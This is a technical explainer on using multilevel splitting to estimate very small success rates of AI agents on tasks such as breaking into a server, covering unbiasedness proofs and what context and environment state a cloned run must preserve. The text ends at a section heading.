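# What must be saved when an AI agent's run is cloned to estimate a tiny success rate

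## How splitting estimates a rare success by copying runs

Splitting is a method for estimating the probability of a rare event in a random process that a computer can repeat many times. The user saves the process whenever it gets partway to the event, starts many copies from the saved points, and calculates the probability from the share of copies that get further. Nuclear physicists used it first, for particles passing through shielding, and it later spread to telecommunications and air traffic. By 2026 researchers were applying it to language models. A natural next step is to apply it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by running commands and reading the results.

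Very small probabilities matter when a system has many users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so something the model does once in a million responses would happen thousands of times daily. With agents, the worry is usually a dangerous task that the agent nearly always fails, such as breaking into a protected server. An evaluator who wants to claim that the agent cannot do the task, or almost never does, needs an upper bound on its success rate. An overestimate makes that claim harder to support than it need be, but an underestimate is worse because it can make a false claim look true.

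### Why plain repetition fails

The obvious way to estimate an agent's success rate is to let it attempt the task many times and count the successes. Each attempt, from start to success or failure, is a run. If each run succeeds with probability p, the evaluator needs 1/p runs on average to see one success, or 100,000 runs when p is one in 100,000.

The fraction of runs that succeed is an unbiased estimate of p, meaning that it would equal p on average if the evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times. Any single estimate can be far off. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) gives the typical error for n runs, as a fraction of p, as about 1/√(pn). At a success rate of one in 100,000, then, 100,000 runs leave an error about as large as p itself. A million runs, roughly the number that Liu and colleagues suggest for events this rare, reduce the error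 to about a third of p, and ten million reduce it to a tenth. That many runs may be practical when each is one short reply from a small model, but an agent's run can last for hours and tie up its own machine.

Most batches of a realistic size will contain no successes. If all n runs in a batch fail, we can still rule out, at 95% confidence, any success rate above roughly 3/n. But this bound is only inversely proportional to n, so ruling out rates above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs, all of them failures.

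### Splitting at fixed levels

Rare successes often require a series of steps that are each much more likely. Suppose every successful run has to pass through measurable stages of progress, called levels, the last of which is success. The success rate is then the probability of reaching the first level, times the probability of reaching the second for a run that has reached the first, and so on. If there are six levels and one in ten of the runs that attempt each level reach it, the success rate is one in a million. An evaluator can measure each one-in-ten probability with a few hundred attempts.

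The difficulty is to get enough attempts at the later stages, which few runs reach. Splitting supplies them by copying. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, set out the simplest version, with levels chosen in advance, for failures in wireless networks. It goes like this:

1. Start a batch of independent runs, say 1,000, and let each continue until it reaches the first level or ends without reaching it.
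2. Save each successful run at the moment it reaches the level. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, specifies that the saved point must include everything the simulator needs in order to restart.
3. Divide the number of runs that reached the level by the number started. This fraction estimates the first probability in the product.
4. Draw starting points for the next stage at random from the saved ones, putting each back after drawing it, until there are again 1,000. Each is a clone, a copy of a run that restarts from the point where the run reached the level.
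5. Let every clone continue with fresh randomness, independently of the others, until it reaches the next level or ends. The fraction that gets there estimates the second probability.
6. Repeat until the last level, then multiply the fractions. If nothing reaches some level, the estimate is zero.

The fresh randomness in step 5 is essential. If a simulator restarts a hundred clones with the same list of random numbers, they will all do the same thing, and the evaluator will count one outcome a hundred times.

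The fractions in the product are not independent, because the clones at each stage descend from the successes of the stage before. L'Ecuyer and colleagues give a short proof that the product is still unbiased, provided that each clone has the same prospects as a real run that reaches that level.

Splitting can require far fewer runs than plain simulation. L'Ecuyer and colleagues consider an idealised case with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, twenty stages that each let through one run in ten, and 1,000 runs or clones per stage. The typical error is about 40% of the true value, whereas a thousand plain runs would almost always give an estimate of zero. They call the case oversimplified, since real stages are neither equally hard nor independent, but it indicates the order of magnitude of the saving.

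The evaluator can either copy every successful run a fixed number of times or fix the total number of clones for each stage and divide it among the saved points. Both methods are unbiased. With a fixed number of copies per run, too many copies make the work grow rapidly from stage to stage, and too few let the runs die out. The best number is about one over the stage's success fraction, so that on average one copy succeeds. Nobody knows that fraction beforehand, so L'Ecuyer and colleagues usually prefer a fixed total. However, a fixed total requires more storage, because the evaluator must finish a whole stage before knowing how many clones each saved point should get, and must keep all the saved points until then. With a fixed number of copies per run, the evaluator can follow a single run and its descendants to the end and hold only one saved point per level.

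If the evaluator fixes the levels in advance, their placement affects how noisy the estimate is but not its average. López and Azarbahram explain that widely spaced levels let few clones through, which makes the fractions noisy, while closely spaced levels require more stages. Adaptive versions set each level according to how far the current batch has got. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe one whose bias disappears only as the number of runs grows.

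### Where the method comes from

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described splitting in a 1951 paper on particles passing through matter (in Householder, Forsythe and Germond, *Monte Carlo method*). When a particle enters a more important region, such as one deeper inside a shield, it splits into two particles that each carry half the weight and then move independently. In 1991 M. and J. Villén-Altamirano published a variant called RESTART, which telecommunications engineers adopted to estimate how often network buffers overflow. It reduces the work by ending most copies once they fall back below the level where they were created. In 1999 Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues proved in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* that, with the right amount of copying, the method is nearly as efficient as any can be, at least for processes that can enter each level in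 only a limited number of ways.

### From text to agents

Language models suit the method well because they produce text one small piece (a token) at a time, choosing each at random from a probability distribution. In Liu and colleagues' version, a clone is a copy of the text so far. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the prompt and that text, so nothing else needs to be saved. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased whatever measure of progress guides the copying. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies an adaptive version that measures progress from the model's internal activations, and reports that it gives estimates of zero less often than plain sampling does. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

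An agent is more than a text generator. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and most agents follow the same pattern. A program called the harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a final message or with a tool call, for instance a request to run a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This goes on, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a final message. One cycle, in which the model writes a message, its tool calls run and the results come back, is a turn. (Bolin uses the word for the whole stretch from the user's request to the final message.)

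The agent's tool calls change things outside the conversation by writing files, starting programs and sending requests to other computers. The environment is the machine or machines that the evaluator runs and the agent acts on, and the evaluator often has to look there to tell whether the run succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by telling the customer it has booked a flight, but the evaluator checks whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

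### An example with a submission limit

In an invented task, an agent must get a program past a grading server. The server accepts up to five submissions per run and returns a pass or fail for each. Most runs never produce a serious attempt, but in 1% of them the agent reaches the level, which is writing a complete candidate program.

By then the agent has used some submissions on fragments, which never pass, to find out what format the server expects. Half the runs that reach the level have one submission left and half have four. The agent then submits versions of its program until one passes or the server refuses any more. Each of these submissions passes with probability 0.02, independently of the others.

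A run with one submission left therefore succeeds with probability 0.02. A run with four left fails only if all four fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98⁴, or 0.0776. The true success rate of the agent is

0.01 × (0.02 + 0.0776)/2 = 0.000488,

about one run in 2,050. An evaluator who can afford 2,000 plain runs should expect one success, and has a 38% chance of seeing none.

Now let the evaluator spend the same number on splitting, with 1,000 runs from the start and 1,000 clones. Suppose everything comes out as the odds would have it. Ten of the 1,000 runs reach the level, five with one submission left and five with four. The evaluator saves all ten and makes 100 clones of each. (Equal shares are slightly less noisy than random draws.) Of the 500 clones with one submission left, 10 succeed. Of the 500 with four left, 39 do. The estimate is

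10/1,000 × 49/1,000 = 0.00049,

which agrees with the true rate to within rounding. The clones also cost less than full runs, since each starts with the program already written.

The counts would vary in a real experiment. The 49 successes descend from only ten runs, and the number reaching the level could easily have been seven or thirteen. The estimate also depends on how many submissions those runs had left. If seven of the ten had arrived with one left and three with four left, the estimate would have been 0.00037 on average. López's approximate formula, which ignores the dependence between stages, gives a typical error of 34% of the true rate. Including the variation in submissions left raises this to about 39%. Plain repetition would need about 13,000 runs to match that error.

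Most of that error comes from the first stage. Doubling the number of clones would reduce the total error only from 39% to 38%, whereas doubling the number of starting runs would reduce it to about 30%. Cloning takes little compute and shows the evaluator what happens after runs reach the level, but it adds no information about how they get there or what state they arrive in.

The arithmetic also assumes that all 100 clones of a run with one submission left have one submission left too, and that one clone's submission does not count against the other 99. Splitting needs these two properties, which López and Azarbahram call restartability and independent continuation. They consider both to be mild requirements that the vast majority of network simulators meet. A simulator holds the whole system inside one program, which the evaluator can copy. In the example, however, the count of submissions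 is on the grading server and may not appear in the agent's conversation or the files on its machine. Copying only the conversation and files may therefore not produce a fair continuation of the original run.

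## What the proof of unbiasedness requires of a clone

A clone must have the same prospects as a real run that reaches the level. The proof that splitting is right on average makes this loose requirement exact, and it separates the mistakes that bias the estimate from those that only make it noisier.

### The proof for fixed levels

The proof tracks the value of a state, which is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from that state. In the grading-server example, the value at the level is 0.02 with one submission left and 0.0776 with four. The value of the starting state is the success rate the evaluator wants to know.

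Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, work backwards from the last level. They adapt a 2011 proof by Amrein and Künsch, who had repaired a flaw in an earlier argument by Garvels. The claim is that, given the states saved at any level, the product of all the later fractions equals, on average, the average value of those states. (If no run reached the level, both count as zero.) In simplified form, the proof goes like this:

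1. At the last level the claim is true, because every saved state is a success with value 1 and no fractions remain to multiply.
2. Suppose the claim is true at level k + 1, and go back to level k, where the evaluator starts N clones from the saved states.
3. The remaining product is the fraction of these clones that reach level k + 1, times all the later fractions. By the claim for level k + 1, it equals on average the fraction that arrive times the average value of the states they arrive in.
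4. The number of arrivals cancels. What remains is an average over all N clones, in which each clone contributes the value of the state in which it reaches level k + 1, or zero if it ends before getting there.
5. **The expected contribution of each clone is the value of the state it started from.**
6. Every saved state gets the same number of clones on average, so the average over clones is the average value of the states saved at level k. The claim is therefore true at level k as well.
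7. Repeating the argument down to the start gives the value of the starting state, which is the success rate.

Step 5 relies on the restart assumption. The step is true by definition for a real run, which can succeed only by reaching level k + 1 and then succeeding from there. The run's value now is therefore the average of its value on arrival, with failures to arrive counted as zero. The step holds for a clone only if the clone reaches level k + 1 as often as the real run would have, and in equally good states.

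In the example, the ten saved runs have an average value of 0.0488, so the expected fraction of successful clones is also 0.0488. A batch with an unlucky mix of remaining submissions gives a low estimate, but other batches give high ones, and the errors average out over many repetitions.

Step 5 strictly requires only that the average value on arrival be correct. But the evaluator does not know any of these values, so the practical way to meet this requirement is to get the whole distribution of what happens next right.

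### The condition in general form

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, state the requirement in a form that covers both fixed and adaptive levels. It uses the idea of a conditional law, the probability distribution of what happens next, given what has happened so far. Their Assumption 2 is that the procedure for making clones, which they call the resampling kernel, must draw each clone from the conditional law of the run given its history up to the level. Let X be a run, Y a clone of X made at level z, and φ any quantity that one can calculate from a complete run. Then

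E[φ(X) | history of X up to z] = E[φ(Y) | X].

The left side averages over all the ways X could have continued from that point, and the right side averages over its possible clones. If φ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the equation means that a clone is exactly as likely to succeed as the original run was when it reached the level. The equation must also hold when X is itself a clone, because from the second level onwards the evaluator is cloning earlier clones.

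The Markov property is the usual way to meet this condition. A process is Markov if its future depends on its past only through its present state. The strong Markov property extends this from fixed times to random ones, such as the first time a run passes a level, provided that an observer could recognise the moment without looking ahead. Bréhier and colleagues note that every Markov process that moves in discrete steps has the strong property. With such a process, the evaluator need only copy the complete state at the moment of crossing and continue the clone under the process's ordinary rules.

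This is sufficient, but the proof requires only that a clone's continuation follow the right conditional law. Bréhier and colleagues give the example of a random walk that must end at zero after a fixed number of steps. A clone made at height 5 with ten steps left would probably miss zero if it continued as an ordinary random walk. The evaluator must draw its continuation from the walks that go from 5 to zero in exactly ten steps, and the estimate is then unbiased.

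Adding information to the state can make a non-Markov process Markov. López studies networks that fail when the delay stays above a threshold for a set number of steps. The current delay does not show how close the network is to failing, so López adds the number of consecutive steps above the threshold to the state. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) does the same for systems with clocks, recording the timer values along with the system's location. An agent's run becomes Markov once the saved state includes everything that affects its future, though the evaluator may not have access to some of that, such as the submission count.

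### Saving the state in which the run arrived

In the algorithm of Bréhier and colleagues, a clone copies its parent up to and including the first moment when progress is strictly above the level. The parent may overshoot the level, for instance when an agent runs a script that completes three subtasks in one turn. The clone must then start from the state the parent reached.

Clones must start from the mixture of states in which runs actually reach the level. Starting them all from one standard state, such as a machine with a finished program and four submissions left, gives the wrong answer even if the agent could reach that state. In the example, the estimate becomes 0.01 × 0.0776, which is 59% too high, because half the runs that reach the level have only one submission left.

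If a run passes two levels in a single turn, it has reached both. The evaluator clones it at the lower level as usual, and the clones immediately count as having reached the upper level.

Bréhier and colleagues also prove that the evaluator can restart a clone from one step before the crossing, provided it repeats that step until the clone again lands above the level and discards the attempts that do not. For an agent, this would mean restoring the state before the decisive turn and rerunning that turn until it crosses. The clones would then arrive in different states, but the evaluator would discard many attempts if the turn was unlikely to cross. An evaluator could easily make the mistake of counting the misses as failed clones. If the turn crosses the level one time in five and a run that misses has no other chance, this makes the estimate five times too low, because the first fraction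 already includes the probability of crossing.

Splitting a path after it crosses a level does not bias the estimate. Hodgson and colleagues use a simulation method that can establish that a path has crossed a level by the end of a block of time, but not exactly when, so they split the path at the end of the block. This gives the same estimate as splitting at the crossing and keeping the copies identical until the block ends, and they prove that it is unbiased. They warn that a long delay can add variance.

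An evaluator who branches three turns after the crossing must count consistently, because some runs will end during those three turns. If the evaluator counts these runs as having reached the level, they must also get their share of clones, all of which fail. The estimate will be too high if the evaluator counts every arrival in the first fraction but clones only the survivors.

### Fresh randomness and independent siblings

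In Bréhier and colleagues' definition of fresh randomness, a clone's continuation is a function of the saved run and a new random variable that is independent of that run and of every random variable used earlier in the procedure.

Reusing a run's old random numbers in its clones can bias the estimate. For example, if a run has two stages and succeeds only by drawing a random number below 0.1 at each, its true success rate is one in 100. If restarting the run resets the random number generator to its original seed, each clone draws the first number again at the second stage. That number must be below 0.1, because the run passed the first stage with it. Every clone therefore succeeds, and the estimate is about one in ten.

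With fixed levels, the proof does not require siblings, the clones of one saved state, to be independent of each other. Step 5 is about one clone at a time, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are correlated. Hodgson and colleagues likewise note that their proof uses only the fact that each descendant, considered on its own, has the right distribution.

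Correlation between clones increases the variance of the estimate. Suppose that in the grading-server example all 100 clones of each saved run get the same new random numbers, and so behave identically. The evaluator then has ten outcomes instead of 1,000. About 60% of such batches contain no successes and give an estimate of zero, and most of the rest give 0.001, about twice the true rate. The average estimate over many batches is still correct.

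Clones can also bias the estimate by interfering with each other. If the grading server treats the 100 clones of a run as the same run, they share its remaining submissions. For a run with one submission left, the expected number of successes among the clones is then 0.02 instead of 2. For a run with four left, it is 0.08 instead of 7.76. The estimate is nearly a hundred times too low because a clone whose submission has already been used no longer has the original run's chance of success, and adding more clones would make the error larger.

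### Branching without hindsight

As a run proceeds, the value of its state changes like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, because each value is the average of the values that could follow it. A gambler cannot profit on average from a rule for when to stop, as long as the rule uses only what has happened so far. This is Doob's optional stopping theorem, and the proof by Bréhier and colleagues relies on it. The restriction on the rule is needed because a gambler who could choose the stopping point in hindsight would always do well.

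The same applies to choosing branch points. Suppose that on the turn after reaching a level, half of all runs find a clue that raises their value to 0.10, and the other half delete their work, which lowers their value to zero. The value at the level is then 0.05. If an evaluator reads the finished transcripts and restarts each run from its most promising turn, half the runs restart after the clue, with value 0.10, and the other half restart before the deletion, with value 0.05. The average is 0.075, so the estimate is 50% too high, even though every restored state is genuine and every clone continues faithfully.

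"The first turn above the level" and "three turns after that" are both legitimate rules. The evaluator may save every turn and look for the crossing in the logs later, because whether a turn was the first above the level depends only on that turn and the ones before it.

A similar restriction applies to the number of clones. Bréhier and colleagues allow it to be random and to depend on anything that happened before the branch point, provided the weights correct for it. An evaluator could therefore make extra clones of runs that take a neglected route to success. But adding clones until the results look good can bias the estimate. López continues each stage until both the attempts and the successes reach set targets, and accepts the resulting bias, which is small only when the targets are large. If the evaluator instead stops a stage at the first success and the true probability is one in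 ten, the average fraction is about 0.26, because a success on the first or second attempt gives a fraction of 1 or 1/2.

### Adaptive levels need more care

Bréhier and colleagues prove that an adaptive algorithm can let a whole batch of runs finish before choosing where to branch, without breaking the rule against hindsight. The algorithm ranks the runs by the furthest progress each made and discards the worst. It replaces them with clones of better runs, made at the point where each better run first passed the furthest progress of the discarded ones. The choice of level uses nothing from beyond the branch points, because following each run until it first exceeds a value z is enough to tell whether the new level is at or below z.

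The details matter, especially when several runs tie for the worst. The correct algorithm discards all of them and makes clones only from states strictly above the level. Bréhier and colleagues tested two plausible variants on a randomly moving particle that had to reach a distant point before drifting back. One variant discarded exactly one run per round, even when there was a tie. The other did the same and also allowed clones to start from states exactly at the level. The results, with 100 runs per batch, were:

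| True probability | One discarded despite ties | Clones also made exactly at the level |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 6.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Every error is an underestimate, which is the dangerous direction, and the worst is by a factor of nearly 100. Extra rounds cause the errors, because each one multiplies the estimate by another fraction below one. Bréhier and colleagues chose large time steps to make the problem visible, and it disappears as the steps shrink. An agent's turns cannot shrink like this, and a progress score such as the number of subtasks completed takes so few values that ties will be common.

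Adaptive levels also change what sibling runs may share. The published proof relies on the runs being independent of one another, given everything up to the current level. One run's furthest progress sets the level for the others, so if the runs are correlated, the level contains information about their futures.

A small invented case shows that dependence between runs can cause bias. Two runs climb steadily and stop at a random height between 0 and 1, and a run succeeds if it stops above 1 − p, for some small p. The runs are linked so that when one stops at height U, the other stops at 1 − U, but each on its own is an ordinary run. The evaluator discards the lower run and clones the higher one from the level where the lower one stopped. The estimate is one half, the fraction of the original runs that passed that level, times the fraction of successes among the two remaining runs. If the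 original runs were independent, the estimate would average almost exactly p. With the linked pair, the higher run succeeds with probability 2p and the clone with probability 1.39p on average, so the estimate averages ½ × (2p + 1.39p)/2, or 0.85p. The same pair would cause no bias if the level were fixed in advance.

The theorem covers clones that restart and continue. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* also uses adaptive levels, but it changes its duplicates with small random moves designed to preserve the distribution above the level. Bréhier and colleagues exclude that kind of problem from their analysis.

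For an agent, fixed levels are the safer choice, because they tolerate correlated siblings and avoid the trouble with ties.

### What the proof does not require

With fixed levels, the measure of progress only has to ensure that every successful run passes every level. In the grading-server example, the level ignores how many submissions are left, which affects a run's chances more than anything else about it, yet the estimate is still unbiased. But a poor measure increases the variance. Bréhier and colleagues tried three measures on a particle that could take either of two routes to its target. After millions of repetitions, the estimates were consistent with each other, but they varied far more with some measures than with others. With few repetitions, they could look biased because rare, very large estimates made up much of the average.

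The proof doesn't require many clones either. In the test with a true probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, the correct algorithm gave the same average, within its error, with 10 runs per batch as with 200. Bréhier and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the estimate with different progress measures and batch sizes. If the results differ by more than their errors can explain, either there were too few repetitions or the implementation is faulty.

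### Continuous time and turns

Hodgson and colleagues point out that most implementations of splitting for continuously moving processes are biased, even though the underlying algorithm is not. A computer usually calculates only approximate positions at certain times. Between two of these times, the path may cross a level and come back without the program detecting it. When the program does detect a crossing, it knows only the approximate time and place, so the clones start from slightly wrong states.

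The remedy is to enclose the path in regions certain to contain it, and shrink those regions until there is no doubt whether the path crossed. In a one-dimensional test with a true probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, this took 19 seconds per estimate, compared with 157 seconds for the finest of the approximate methods. In two dimensions it took almost nine hours, while the approximate methods took less than two minutes.

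Some processes avoid the problem because they stay in one state for a random time and then jump to another, so a computer can simulate them exactly, without dividing time into small steps. *Limit Theorems for Cloning Algorithms* (Angeli, Grosskinsky and Johansen, 2019) analyses a related cloning method for such processes.

An agent's run is closer to this second kind, since it advances in turns. If the evaluator measures progress only at the end of each turn, the first turn that ends above a level can be identified exactly. No successful run can be allowed to skip a level, however. An agent that writes its program and submits it successfully in a single turn never ends a turn with a complete program that hasn't yet passed. If the evaluator checks only for that state, it discards the run and the estimate is too low. Counting every success as having reached all the levels solves this.

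The end of a turn is also a convenient time to save the run, because the agent does nothing to its machine while the model is writing the next message. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from failures while training agents, uses these gaps to save the environment without delaying the run, and does not let a save overlap with an action. But programs the agent left running in the background keep running during the gap. If the conversation is saved at the end of the turn and the machine half a minute later, the clone starts from a combination of conversation and machine state that never occurred in the original run.

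## What counts as the state of an agent's run

The evaluator needs to define "state" to avoid starting a clone from a state that no real run was ever in. The word can mean at least four things here, and they differ greatly in how much the evaluator has to save.

### Four notions of state

The broadest definition of a run's state is the full physical state of every computer involved, including memory, disks, processors, data travelling over the network, and any remote servers the agent has contacted. A clone started from the same full physical state would certainly have the same chance of success as the original run. But an evaluator cannot save the internal state of someone else's server, and most of the rest, such as which part of the disk holds the agent's program, does not affect the chance of success.

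A Markov state keeps only what affects the future. One way to find such a state is to group physical states that differ only in irrelevant details. This works if, for any two groups, every state in the first has the same probability of moving to the second in one step. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates this condition, called lumpability, from a classic theorem. Suppose that in the grading-server example we put all states with a complete program into one group. The next submission fails with probability 0.98. If it fails, a run with one submission left is over, while a run with four left continues. The grouping is therefore too coarse, because these two states have different probabilities of moving to the group of failed runs. Separating the states by the number of submissions left fixes this.

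A success-sufficient state determines a run's probability of success, but not everything else about its future. For example, one run might have a 0.1 chance of reaching the next level and a 0.5 chance of succeeding from there, while another has a 0.5 chance of reaching the level and a 0.1 chance of succeeding from there. Both succeed with probability 0.05. If clones of the first run start from the second run's state, the fractions that reach the level and then succeed will be wrong, but their product will be right on average.

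Whether a state is success-sufficient depends on the agent. A model that gives up after its first rejection succeeds with probability 0.02 whether it has one submission left or four, so the evaluator can ignore the number left. If the model keeps trying after a rejection, that number affects its chance of success.

In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the conversation, searching for short programs that condense an agent's history while preserving its success rate. The best programs cut the average amount of text the model had to read by up to 71% on simulated household tasks and 57% on simulated science experiments. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% interval −1.8 to +5.3). The search limits losses in success but not gains, which suits an evaluator who needs an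 upper bound. But an uncertainty of a few percentage points is far too large when the success rate is one in 2,050. A program chosen because it preserves common successes may also discard a detail needed only for rare ones.

The weakest notion requires restored states to be right only on average. Individual clones may start in the wrong state, as long as restoring doesn't change the average value of the states at that level. For example, an evaluator who cannot read the submission count might toss a coin to give each clone either one or four submissions. Many clones would differ from their parents, but the average value would still be 0.0488.

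With fixed levels, an unbiased estimate of the success rate requires only that this weakest notion hold at every level, because the proof uses only the average value of the restored states. The three stronger notions also guarantee that average, along with more than the proof needs.

The coin toss is right only on average, and that average depends on which runs reach the level. Suppose a newer model wastes fewer submissions, so that 90% of its runs arrive with four left. The true average value is then 0.0719, but the coin toss still gives 0.0488, so the estimate is about a third too low. Moving the level can also change the mix of runs. If the evaluator adds a requirement that the program pass the agent's own tests, and runs that experimented more on the server meet it more often, then most runs at the new level will have one submission left and the coin toss will give too high an estimate.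 Finally, the runs that reach a second level are themselves clones, so an average calculated from uninterrupted runs may not apply to them.

Lumpability theory has a similar distinction. *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems* (2010) defines a grouping of states as strongly lumpable if the grouped process is Markov for every starting distribution, and weakly lumpable if it is Markov for at least one. According to *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024), weak lumpability holds if the states within each group start in particular proportions.

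Chemists sometimes rely on averages of this kind deliberately. In milestoning, they divide a molecule's path with a series of surfaces and simulate each stretch separately. *Multiscale Estimation of Binding Kinetics Using Brownian Dynamics, Molecular Dynamics and Milestoning* starts its simulations from an equilibrium distribution on each surface rather than from the states in which earlier simulations arrived. *Unifying Single-Channel Permeability From Rare-Event Sampling and Steady-State Flux* reports that a version of this method gives exact average travel times if successive transitions between surfaces are statistically independent. The position of a potassium ion in a channel became uncorrelated with its earlier position within at most 7.6 picoseconds, less than the shortest wait between transitions, which was 9.0 picoseconds. If the surfaces had been much closer together, the transitions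 would probably not have been independent. There is no reason to expect an agent's behavior to become independent of its earlier steps between levels, since the model rereads the conversation on every turn.

### The whole history as the state

Any process is Markov if its state is defined as the whole history of the run, because the past adds nothing to a state that already contains it.

Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman (2008) showed in *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact* that cloning is exact even for non-Markovian processes if each copy inherits its parent's full history. One of their tests was a random walk on a grid that always moves to one of the neighbouring points it has visited least often, so each step depends on the entire path. A walk succeeded if it reached a wall 15 steps to the right before a wall one step to the left. Cloning gave a success rate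 of 10.865% and plain simulation gave 10.854%, a difference within the statistical error.

The method works because the program needs only the list of points visited to choose the next step. Similarly, a language model that only writes text needs only the text so far to choose the next token.

An agent's transcript contains its messages, its tool calls and the outputs that came back. In principle, these determine a probability distribution for the next output, but nobody can calculate that distribution for a real machine. The evaluator can only sample from it by running the next command on a machine in the state the transcript describes. Suppose the agent installed a library and then ran some tests that passed. If the evaluator gives a clone the complete transcript but a clean machine, the same tests will fail because the library is missing.

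### Why the context and the environment must match

A partially observed Markov decision process is a standard model for this situation. The world has a hidden state. Each time the agent acts, this state changes at random, with probabilities that depend on its current value and the action, and the agent receives an observation that reveals only part of the result. As *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) explains, the hidden state is enough to predict how the world will respond. But the agent cannot see that state, so it has to choose its actions using its past actions and observations.

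Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, a system that trains coding agents by restarting failed attempts partway through, write this in a form that suits agents. Let h be the context, which is everything the model is shown when it chooses its next action, and let e be the environment. On turn t:

- the model draws its message and tool calls from a distribution that depends on h_t;
- executing the calls produces a new environment e_{t+1} and an output, which are drawn from a distribution that depends on e_t and the calls;
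- the harness adds the calls and the output to h_t, and possibly shortens the result, to produce h_{t+1}.

The context determines the probabilities of the agent's next action, and the environment determines the probabilities of that action's results. Two agents can have identical machines when only one has the grading server's required format in its context. Two agents can also have identical transcripts but different numbers of submissions left, for instance if each submitted its fragments through a script that printed only the final response.

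The evaluator therefore needs the joint state, which is the context and the environment at the same moment. SPROUT saves it only between turns. In the middle of a turn, the model has already issued a list of tool calls and the machine has executed only some of them, so no context matches the machine's state.

One half is easier to restore than the other. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) make a similar division between an agent's "epistemic state", which a user can always roll back by cutting the context short, and the "world state", which a user can roll back only in part. They count an action as compensable if a second action makes its result acceptable, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email. That may satisfy a user, but it does not restore the original state for a clone, because the recipient now has two emails.

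Even the joint state is not always Markov, because the environment includes only the machines that the evaluator runs. If an outside service stores information that affects the run, such as a submission count, two runs in the same joint state can have different chances of success.

### Drawing the hidden state afresh

Instead of copying the parent's hidden state, the evaluator can sometimes give a clone a new one, drawn at random from the probability distribution of hidden states given the parent's record. This can help when the record is complete but part of the environment cannot be saved.

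Let H be the record of a run up to the level. It includes the context and any logs that the evaluator keeps. Let S be the hidden state of everything else, and let V(H, S) be the value of the two together. The record usually leaves several hidden states possible, with probabilities b(s | H). This distribution is the belief state. The average value of a run with record H is

v(H) = Σ b(s | H) V(H, s),

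where the sum is over all the possible hidden states s.

A clone that inherits its parent's hidden state succeeds with probability V(H, S). This probability varies among parents with the same record, but its average is v(H) because their hidden states occur with probabilities b(s | H). A clone with a freshly drawn hidden state also succeeds with probability v(H), so step 5 of the proof holds on average over runs with the same record, and the estimate remains unbiased. The same argument applies at the next level because a record and a fresh hidden state have the same joint distribution as a record and an inherited one.

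In the grading-server example, suppose the transcript gives no clue to how many submissions are left, so one and four are equally likely. The coin toss is then a correct fresh draw. It also spreads the clones over both possibilities, which reduces the typical error from 39% of the true rate to 34%. If a better model is more likely to have four left, the evaluator must change the odds, because the draw has to follow the distribution for the agent being tested.

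The result requires that the levels and the branching rule depend only on the record. For example, suppose an agent has started downloading a large file in the background, and every successful run needs that file. The evaluator checks the disk, sees that the file is complete, and counts this as reaching a level. The agent has not checked yet, so the transcript contains nothing about the finished download. Perhaps only one in five runs with the same transcript has the complete file. If the evaluator draws fresh machine states that match the transcript alone, four-fifths of the clones will start without the complete file that every parent had, and the estimate will be too low. The evaluator can fix this by adding its own observation to the record and drawing only from states in which the file is complete.

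Bréhier and colleagues similarly had to add the time of the crossing to the recorded information for their variant that restarts a clone one step before the crossing. This ensures that the newly drawn state comes only from steps that cross.

Programs that plan under partial observation often make such draws. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes POMCP, a widely used planner that keeps a collection of possible hidden states for each history and starts every simulated continuation from one chosen at random. Jiang (2025), in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*, treats drawing from the belief state as the correct way to reset a simulator to a given history. Loading a saved copy of the simulator's memory restores just one of the hidden states that the history allows, which is a problem when estimating the value of that particular history. In splitting,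 however, the differences between saved copies average out over many runs.

Exact draws can take a great deal of work. One method is to start a new environment, execute the recorded actions, and keep the result only if every output matches the record. This requires no model calls, because the actions are already known. But if each output has a 90% chance of matching, a run of 100 turns will match about once in 38,000 attempts. Jiang notes that the work required grows exponentially with the length of the history. The method is practical only when nearly all the outputs are predictable.

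Jiang proves that an approximate draw changes a value by at most the largest possible reward times the total variation distance between the approximate and true belief states. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a distance of 0.01 can change the value by up to 0.01. An error of that size is small for a task the agent usually completes, but it could make a state whose true value is 0.001 appear to have a value of zero.

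### Adding variables to the state

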